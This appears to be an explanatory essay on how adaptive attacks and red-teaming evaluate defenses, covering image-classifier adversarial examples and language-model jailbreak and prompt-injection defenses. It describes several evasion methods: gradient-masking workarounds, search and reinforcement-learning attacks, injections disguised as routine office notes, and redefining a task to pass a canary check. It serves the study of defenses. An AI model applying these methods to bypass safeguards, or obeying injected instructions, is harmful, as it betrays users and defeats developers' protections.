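# Adaptive attacks and what red-teaming can prove about AI defenses

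## What adaptive attacks and red teams are, and what a failed attack can show

An adaptive attack is an attack on a machine-learning system designed or tuned against the particular defense that system uses. Red-teaming is the practice of having people or programs attack a system so that its owner learns of weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Both ideas come from computer security, and both matter when a company hires testers to attack its chatbot, the testers fail, and the company has to decide what it has learned.

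Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses for image classifiers and similar systems, that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defenses are incorrect. They attributed much of this to the testing, which is hard to do well and can easily make a defense look stronger than it is.

### The terms

Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model, for example by talking a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison although its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model will read. For example, a line in an email might tell a mail assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant follows it as if the user had written it. *Strengthening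 AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes this weakness to the lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted outside data. Current agents (models that act through tools such as email or a command line) generally receive both in a single combined input.

A narrow jailbreak gets one specific behavior out of a model, such as an insulting poem about a named politician, and little else. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that gets a model to do a whole class of prohibited tasks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies compares it to a recipe that keeps producing accurate, harmful answers over the many exchanges that a real project needs.

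A defense is a research method for stopping such attacks. A simple one repeats the user's request after any outside document so that the model still follows it. Another is a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. For example, it might check every reply before the user sees it and withhold any that looks like instructions for making a nerve agent. Defenses that a company runs in a live product are called safeguards. A public chatbot that combines training to refuse with a classifier on its replies has two. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* applies the word to technical measures developers use to try to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

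A red team is a group that a system's owner invites to attack it, such as ten specialists whom a developer hires for the two weeks before a launch. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay, say, $5,000 to any outsider who reports a working way past the filter.

### Three ways to test a defense

Suppose a hypothetical company trains a classifier to block jailbreaks and tests it on 100 known jailbreaks from public forums. The classifier blocks all 100, and the company announces an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) of 0%. An outsider then guesses that the classifier has learned what those particular texts look like. She rewords them without changing the requests, and most get through.

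The 0% was accurate. It came from a static evaluation, which tests a defense against a fixed list of known attacks, and it showed that the filter recognizes attacks written before the filter existed. A deployed filter also has to stop new attacks.

The company could instead have run a generic attack algorithm, which searches for working inputs automatically. The widely used GCG algorithm tunes a short string that goes into the prompt along with the request. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that it uses 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (word fragments). GCG optimizes the string against the model, and nothing in its search steers it around the filter. If its strings look like gibberish and the filter blocks gibberish, the company will get a second 0% that is little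 better evidence of security than the first.

An adapted attack is designed around the defense being tested. If the defense is a filter, the tester considers what it might be reacting to, uses its verdicts to guide the search, and keeps only the candidates that pass the filter and still change the model's behavior. The simplest version is rewording by hand. Nasr and colleagues say researchers now test language-model defenses with fixed lists of attacks, generic algorithms on small budgets, or both, and argue that neither method is enough.

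CAISI measured how much the choice of attacks can change a test's result. It tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks in which an agent meets planted instructions. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. New attacks that CAISI and UK AISI red-teamers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed them on a random subset of the user tasks and measured them on held-back tasks, so the increase does not come from tuning to the test items. The model is now old, and the 81% is not evidence about its successors, but the finding that two tests of the same model can differ this much still applies.

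*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive tests only as a baseline, since an attacker who knows the deployed defense will probably optimize against it. Non-adaptive tests are still common. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defense that rewrites the user's prompt by a rule before the model sees it, separates attackers who are unaware of any defense, attackers who know that one exists, and attackers who know the rule itself. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they directly test only robustness to the unaware attacker, a level of testing that Carlini and colleagues had called a bare minimum seven years earlier. The paper expressly claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule, which is more candid than many papers are.

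### What the attacker knows, and how often they try

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, which its owners can change, has to stay secret. Security engineers generalized this into Kerckhoffs's principle, that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design.

Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning, but allowed a defender to keep a small piece of information secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws anew for each input can qualify. A fixed random offset that it adds to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the offset. The invented filter does badly by this standard. Its weakness is that it learned from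 forum texts, and a former employee may reveal this, or a patient outsider can infer it from a few dozen probes.

Many real attackers will not know the design, and that ignorance will slow them down for a while. But the principle is about what a tester should give a defense credit for, and a delay that one leaked document can end deserves little credit.

The number of tries matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. Language models' responses are partly random, so an attack that fails once may work a minute later. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 5% of the time then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. Whether a 5% attack success rate is a minor problem or a near-certain break therefore depends on how many tries the attacker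 gets.

Measured success rates also rise with repeated tries, though not always as fast as the formula predicts. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), agents with a guardrail written into their prompt obeyed injected instructions at an estimated rate of 45.4% for one try, 82.7% for three and 99.5% for ten. The formula predicts about 84% for three and 99.8% for ten, so the tries were close to independent. (The experiments were small, and the interval around the one-try figure runs from 28% to 60%.) When CAISI repeated each of five hijacking attacks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts practically 100%. The prediction was too high because the five tasks differed a good deal. Some hijacks worked most of the time and others seldom did, and repeating an attack helps little when it has almost no chance of working. Reports of a success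 rate should therefore include the number of tries and what was averaged.

The attack success rate also depends on the unit counted, such as an attempt or a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so the success rate per model was 100%. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and a buyer choosing between them would want to know that number.

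### A ceiling without a floor

Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) defines the cost to break a system, *C*, as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A successful attack puts an upper limit on *C*. If a tester sells the company a working attack for $500, then *C* is at most $500, since a criminal could have bought the same attack at the same price.

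Suppose a red team spends $50,000 and finds nothing. This doesn't show that *C* is at least $50,000, because *C* is the cost of the cheapest possible route, and the team has learned only about the routes it tried. Someone else may start on the right route and finish in an afternoon, as the outsider did with the invented filter after 100 failures.

Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks also very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them, and that such mistakes are hard to notice. The defense's builders have an incentive to stop looking for these mistakes once the attacks fail.

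A successful attack sets an upper bound on the effort needed to break a defense, and that bound tends to fall. Davies reports that his team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to jailbreak another that came out six months later. One skilled team needed those seven hours to find a working attack, and anyone given the finished technique would need far less time.

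Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. A system with no known holes may be secure, or it may have holes that nobody has found yet. Observation also can't disprove a prediction that someone will break a given system, unless the prediction includes a date. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show that the password was safe, or that people who would call it unsafe are wrong. To be useful, a claim about a safeguard has to specify a time period, and usually an attacker.

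Schechter thought a company could use rewards to establish the missing lower bound on the cost of breaking its system. The company would offer a reward for every vulnerability, fix each one reported, and continue until the reports stopped. Anyone able to find another vulnerability for less than the reward would already have done so and collected the reward, so the company could claim that breaking its system costs at least that much. He pointed to RSA, the cryptography company, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys. The argument assumes that everyone capable of finding a vulnerability has heard of the offer, has had time to act on it, and prefers the reward to whatever else the vulnerability would bring them. The last assumption is doubtful for an attacker who wants the harm itself.

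A correct proof can also give a lower bound on a defense's robustness, whereas attacks give an upper bound, in the terms of Carlini and colleagues. In 2019 the available proofs covered specific sets of examples and small changes to them, and the best unproven defenses appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an adaptive, automated attacker. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a check on the model's responses in the application's own code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those failed attacks don't prove that the check is secure, but they deserve more weight than the same number against a model would, because an engineer can read the check's code and reason about what it lets through.

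### The question, and four answers to it

A red team of ten people working full time for two weeks puts in about 800 hours. But a company, regulator or customer cares about whether the deployed system can resist everyone who will try to break it over its lifetime, with whatever skill, time and tools they have. More testing of the same kind closes this gap slowly. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker looks for one on purpose. Statistical bounds help only to the extent that the testers resemble the attackers who come later. Researchers and institutes have settled on roughly four answers to the question of what a clean red-team result can show.

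Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, broke 12 published language-model defenses with adapted attacks. They argue that a failed attack doesn't prove a defense works, because the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They set no tight limit on the attacker's computing budget because they were testing whether a defense works rather than how hard it is to beat.

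UK AISI, including Davies's team, wants to measure that difficulty, much in the spirit of Schechter's remark that "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do." UK AISI drew up a safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In this one, red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer feeds that estimate into a model of uplift, the help an attacker gains from the AI beyond what other tools give.

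Advocates of monitoring and repair expect any safeguard to fail somewhere, so they focus on spotting misuse, taking reports from outsiders and fixing each flaw quickly. In September 2025, UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also explored adapting the software industry's practice of vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

Defenses that offer guarantees by design put limits in the code around the model instead of relying on the model to resist attacks, so an attack that fools the model can do little damage. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* takes this approach, with fixed rules that the model cannot override, human approval for actions, and tracking of untrusted data.

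## The case for distrust: image-classifier defenses broken by adapted attacks

People who distrust reported robustness by default, as Nasr and colleagues do, are mostly generalizing from experience. Much of that experience comes from image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category such as "truck" or "frog". Between 2017 and 2020, three studies adapted attacks to published classifier defenses and found that most of the reported protection disappeared. The classifiers are small and old by today's standards, but a company testing a chatbot's filter can make many of the same mistakes.

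### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For images, "slightly" often means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the changed image looks the same as the original. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images the model still classifies correctly after an attacker makes the worst change they can find within the limit.

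Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step method for finding such changes. Neural networks learn by reducing a loss *J*, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

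x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters.

Suppose a classifier tells 3s from 7s in greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.5 or −0.5 and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means 3, and one image of a 3 scores +2. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but all 784 together lower it by 3.92, to −1.92, so the classifier labels the image a 7. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.14, because most of the changes would cancel out.

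Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small changes in their inputs because they behave largely linearly. Their method made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step method was designed for speed, and that an attacker gets better results by taking many smaller steps. The usual multi-step method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient after each step and adjusts the image to keep it within the limit. The three studies used some form of PGD against most of the defenses they examined.

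### How a defense can hide the gradient

Suppose the owner of the invented classifier adds a defense that rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before computing the score. This sounds reasonable, since rounding ought to wipe out small changes. Here is what happens when the owner tests it with the one-step attack:

1. The gradient measures the effect of an extremely small change to a pixel. Almost every pixel lies between two rounding thresholds, so an extremely small change leaves its rounded value as it was.
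2. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every pixel, and the formula adds almost nothing to the image.
3. The classifier gets the nearly untouched image right. Over a whole test set, accuracy under attack comes out about the same as ordinary accuracy, and the defense looks perfect.
4. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when choosing her direction, and changes each pixel by 0.01 as before. About one pixel in ten crosses a threshold, and its rounded value jumps by 0.1. The average change per pixel is still 0.01, so the score still falls by about 3.9 and the classifier answers 7.

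The defense stopped the attack's search from working but left the model vulnerable, a problem researchers call gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the defense's design makes masking inevitable, and it distinguishes three causes. Some defenses contain a step, like the rounding, that no useful gradient passes through. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed on one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Others run the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

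An attacker can work around each cause. For a step that blocks the gradient, the attacker can run the image through the real defense but use a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. For randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, and for a long chain, rewrite the problem to avoid it.

A tester can often notice masking without knowing its cause. One sign is that a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed. Raising the limit ε until the attacker can turn any image solid grey should also bring accuracy down to chance or below, and if it doesn't, the attack is malfunctioning. One defense in the 2018 study, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a string of zeros and ones. Combined with training on attack images, it had a reported accuracy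 of 80% against a direct attack. Images built to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a sign of masking because an attacker with full access to a model should do better than one without it. An adapted attack lowered accuracy to 30%.

### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 some researchers had switched from trying to classify altered images correctly to trying to detect them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten methods in the first seven papers to propose detectors. They used an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, an attacker who knows everything about it, and an attacker who knows what kind it is but has to train her own copy.

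Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than reported even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One had detected simple attacks 99% of the time. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered ones. When they adapted their attacks to the detectors, all ten failed. Evading most of them required changes to the image at most slightly larger than those needed without a detector. The best detector, which checked whether the model's answers stayed stable when parts of the network were switched off at random, required changes about five times larger on small color photographs, but these changes were still invisible.

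A detector can pass a test for the wrong reason. One was based on the observation that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images. MNIST digits are surrounded by a black border, and typical attacks put faint marks on it. An attacker could avoid producing the difference by not changing the border. On color photographs, which have no such border, the difference disappeared.

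The random-switching detector also withstood their first adapted attack, still catching 60% of the altered images. They found that the attack's objective was hard to optimize, rewrote it, and reached 98% success. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defense survived an adaptive attack.

Seven of the ten methods came without code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. The rebuilt detectors may differ from the originals, so individual numbers call for some caution, though the overall result calls for less. Keeping a detector secret also did not help much. Against one detector, images tuned on the attacker's own copy worked 98% of the time.

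### Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to an attacker with full knowledge of the model but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Adapted attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each paper had placed on the attacker.

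One of the defenses resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack that averages over many of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy on the tested images fell from 32.8% to zero. They only partly broke one defense, which redrew each digit with a generative model, and their best attack on it worked 45% of the time.

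The strict count is slightly lower than seven of nine, because one of the seven was a method for characterizing adversarial examples that its authors said they hadn't intended as a defense.

### Thirteen defenses whose authors mostly knew better, 2020

These studies changed how researchers tested defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and circumvented all of them. At least three of the papers had no explicit adaptive test, so only the others show that a defense can pass its own adaptive test and still be broken. The researchers behind twelve of the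 thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

The table lists six of the defenses. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. The limit is 8/255, except for the ensemble trained to disagree, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Originally reported | After the new attack | Why the original attack was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of models trained to disagree | 48% accuracy | 0% | It stopped after 10 steps |
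| Ensemble using error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic in the code spoiled the gradient |
| Network that keeps only its largest activations, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 0.16% | It used too few steps, or images made for other models |
| Detector that adds noise and watches for changes | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected | It produced images with unusually high confidence, which the detector picks up |
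| Averaging over mixtures with other images | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% | It averaged finished attack images when it should have averaged gradients |
| Set of adversarially trained detectors | 55% accuracy | 37% | Its objective didn't match what counts as a successful attack |

Some of these defenses were very easy to break. For the ensemble trained to disagree, tripling the size of the attack's steps cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times on the remaining images, fooled the ensemble on all of them. Most of the drop came from properly running the type of attack used in the original evaluation.

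Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of the defense in the last row had done everything right, and expected it to hold. The defense has one detector per category and picks the category whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack pushed up the highest score among the wrong categories, but it could do that by raising every detector's score equally, which used up the allowed change to the image without changing the answer. The new attack chose one wrong category at a time and raised its score relative to the others.

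Sometimes the original results already gave reason for doubt. For the defense that mixes images together, the paper's own adaptive attack did hardly better than an attack that ignored the defense, which suggests that the attack was not really adapted to it. Under the new attack, the defended model reached 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying model reached without mixing.

Competent researchers, several of whom had read the earlier studies, still tested their defenses with weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers breaking defenses are partly to blame, because they tend to show only the final, successful attack and leave out the failed attempts and the reasoning. Researchers building the next defense then copy an attack that was adapted to a different one. All thirteen breaks used techniques already in the literature, so better testing could have found them. Carlini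 and colleagues had noted that builders have an incentive to stop once their own attacks fail, which probably contributed too.

### What held up

The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not break were both forms of adversarial training, which means generating attack images against the model during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. In symbols, the training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the attacker has chosen the worst change δ within the limit:

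min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried adversarial training with their one-step attack and cut a network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD to generate the training attacks and argued that a model robust to PGD would resist all attacks that rely only on gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce that model's accuracy below what the paper claimed. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 perturbation limit, where several of the broken defenses fell to 0%. In the 2018 and 2020 studies, adding another defense to adversarial training sometimes left the model weaker than adversarial training alone, because the added defense had made the attacks used in training less effective.

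The model still misclassifies about half of the attacked images, and it mainly resists the kind of change it saw in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below that of random guessing.

Standardized attack suites also remained in use. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that requires no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10%. The public leaderboard RobustBench now ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool.

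AutoAttack prevents careless testing, but it is still a generic attack. It covered four of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where hand-built attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defenses, such as those that reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues explained that no suite of attacks can prove a defense robust, because for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. An AutoAttack score is therefore an upper bound on a model's robustness, though probably a fairly tight one for plain adversarially trained models.

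Robust image classification remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit, published between 2018 and 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested seventeen RobustBench models on ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, with a limit of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The eleven weaker models classified 70% to 79% of unaltered images correctly but only 39% to 54% under AutoAttack, and each lost between 21 and 37 percentage points.

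### Does the record exaggerate?

The share of defenses broken in published attacks is probably higher than the share that would be broken if researchers attacked all of them, because researchers choose which defenses to attack and have little to publish when they fail. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they attacked in 2020, but they did not choose them at random. They picked papers that each illustrated a distinct idea, and dropped any that they expected to fail in the same situations as one already chosen. Had the thirteen been a random sample, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of all such defenses can be broken.

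This objection applies less to the three studies than to a list of breaks gathered from scattered papers. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven detection papers to appear. Athalye and colleagues examined every defense of one type at one conference and reported that two survived. Tramèr and colleagues published results for every defense they had initially selected and say they did not choose among them by outcome. But the samples are still small, and nobody knows whether a study in which most defenses had held would have attracted the same attention.

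"Broken" also covers different outcomes. Some defenses fell to zero accuracy, while the detectors in the last row of the table kept 37%. Croce and Hein count any drop below the reported figure as a break, however small.

Published defenses are also a selected group, because a defense paper normally appears only if its authors' own attacks failed. That failure tells a reader little unless the attacks were good. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 proposed defenses work, and that the authors' tests miss the flaw in half of the other 90. Then 55 papers report success, but only 10 of them (18%) describe a working defense. If the tests missed only one flaw in twenty, the figure would be 69%. The three studies don't establish the true miss rate, but they found so many misses, including by authors who had tried to adapt their attacks, that it must have been high in these years.

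This record is enough to justify disbelief when a new defense is called robust because its builders tried and failed to break it, though it doesn't show that every defense can be broken. The disbelief should be stronger when the defense is complicated or makes gradients hard to compute, and weaker when outsiders have spent years attacking it, as they have with adversarial training.

It also includes little about the resources a real attacker would need to break a defense. Athalye and colleagues, like Nasr and colleagues, reject tight limits on the attacker's computing power, and they say that a defense that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness. A system owner who only needs to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile might disagree, but Tramèr and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen defenses they studied.

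## The case for distrust: language-model defenses broken by adapted attacks

Language-model defenses have fared much like image-classifier defenses, although strong attacks on text are harder to build. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and fully or substantially broke all 12. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, while most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues released the work in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

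Text is harder to attack automatically than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. Gradient attacks on text calculate a change to the embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent word fragments), then substitute the nearest real fragment, which may affect the model quite differently from the calculated change. Nasr and colleagues call these attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

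A well-run PGD attack on an adversarially trained image classifier probably comes close to the worst case. No automated attack on text is known to do the same, so surviving one is weaker evidence that a language-model defense is robust.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as a four-step loop. Suppose a company puts a detector in front of its mail assistant, and an attacker wants a planted email to make the assistant write to a stranger.

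1. Propose: she writes one or more candidate emails.
2. Score: she runs them against the defended assistant and rates the results. An email that the detector only just blocks rates higher than one it blocks with full confidence.
3. Select: she keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: she uses what she has learned to write the next batch, and starts again.

A static evaluation stops after step 2. It also usually records only success or failure, which gives an attacker almost nothing to improve on.

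Four kinds of attacker can run this loop. One uses the model's gradients to propose changes to word fragments. Nasr and colleagues used this gradient attack against only one defense.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model without safety training writes the adversarial text. It proposes a version, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per target. Training then adjusts its weights to favor texts that scored well. The attacking model also receives the methodology section of the paper that proposed the defense, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

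The search attack evolves a pool of texts without changing the writing model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising candidates, eight at a time, and a critic model grades each result from 1 to 10 and explains the grade. The search could query the target up to 800 times, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The fourth kind of attacker is human, and Nasr and colleagues recruited several hundred people through a public contest. For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they counted the defense as not robust if any of those attacks succeeded.

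### The twelve defenses

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, so that the model can tell where it came from and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds text optimized with gradients to make the model refuse harmful requests.

Four of the defenses are detectors that screen text for attacks: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a proprietary Google service. The first three are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. MELON is a different type of defense. It runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, instructions in the tool output must be causing them.

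The table shows how seven of these defenses did on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that CAISI also used. The static attack is the benchmark's standard template. The search figures give the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working injection within its 800 queries, not the share of attempts that worked.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adapted search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adapted search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
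|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A company that tested a new defense on that model with the standard template would have measured a 0% attack success rate and could have published it, even though the rate was also 0% without the defense.

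Nasr and colleagues summarize their results for the two prompting defenses in the table by saying that attack success rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with search. In their detailed results, the 1% comes from spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly reduced even the static attack's success. Successful injections against sandwiching often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, so reminding the model of what the user wanted did not help.

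They also conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness beyond the undefended model. That fits three of the four models they tested, but on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The drop may be partly luck, because the search's results vary a good deal from run to run and they ran it once per scenario, but the figures don't support their conclusion for that model. RPO, the third prompting defense, did no better than the others. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack beat RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

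The detectors failed because an attacker can fool a model and its detector together, a weakness Carlini and Wagner had found in image detectors in 2017. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes about policies and logging, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging many real notes. Two of the detectors already flagged too much. With Protect AI's detector or PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without them. PIGuard's 71% is the best result in the Gemini column, but it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain if someone tuned the detector to let normal work through.

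Three more defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on the static benchmark and 96% of the time under search. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested against both StruQ, which aims to stop injected text from steering a model's answer, and Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense. Against StruQ, it mostly worked by imitating system-level instructions. Unlike the adversarial training that held up for image classifiers, these three defenses mostly used attacks prepared in advance, and the training did not carry over to new ones.

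The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, relies on a secret, as MELON does. It instructs a detector model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the word. The original paper reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack produced texts that passed this check and switched the protected model to a different task. The model performed that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The texts redefined the terms of the assigned task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

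Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much knowing a defense's design helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no knowledge of the defense succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. When the attacker knew the design, success rose to 95%.

### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for first place. Each of its 40 challenges paired an ordinary task with something the attacker wanted the agent to do. Contestants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, and saw whether the attack had worked. A success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the injection in tokens, and the shortest successful injection in each challenge also won $200. The organizers hid the models' names and did not tell contestants that defenses might be running.

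The contestants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on sandwiching, 69 on MELON, and hundreds on the detectors.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. That sounds like a clear win for people, but the comparison sets up to several hundred contestants against one run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. So most of the human advantage came from numbers. A company that had hired only the best of the three would have left about a quarter of the scenarios unbroken, though other contestants broke every one. (The three may also have put less effort into some scenarios than others.)

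The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower, and it didn't reliably fall when a defense was running. Nasr and colleagues compared this share with and without a defense for 30 model-defense pairings, and it was higher with the defense in 17 of them. This is weak evidence that the defenses made things worse, since contestants differed in skill and some resubmitted the same text many times, but it does suggest that most of the defenses did little to slow contestants down. The exception was MELON, which lowered the share for five of six models, including a drop from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode. Contestants still got past MELON, but only after many more failures.

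### Eight defenses on small agents

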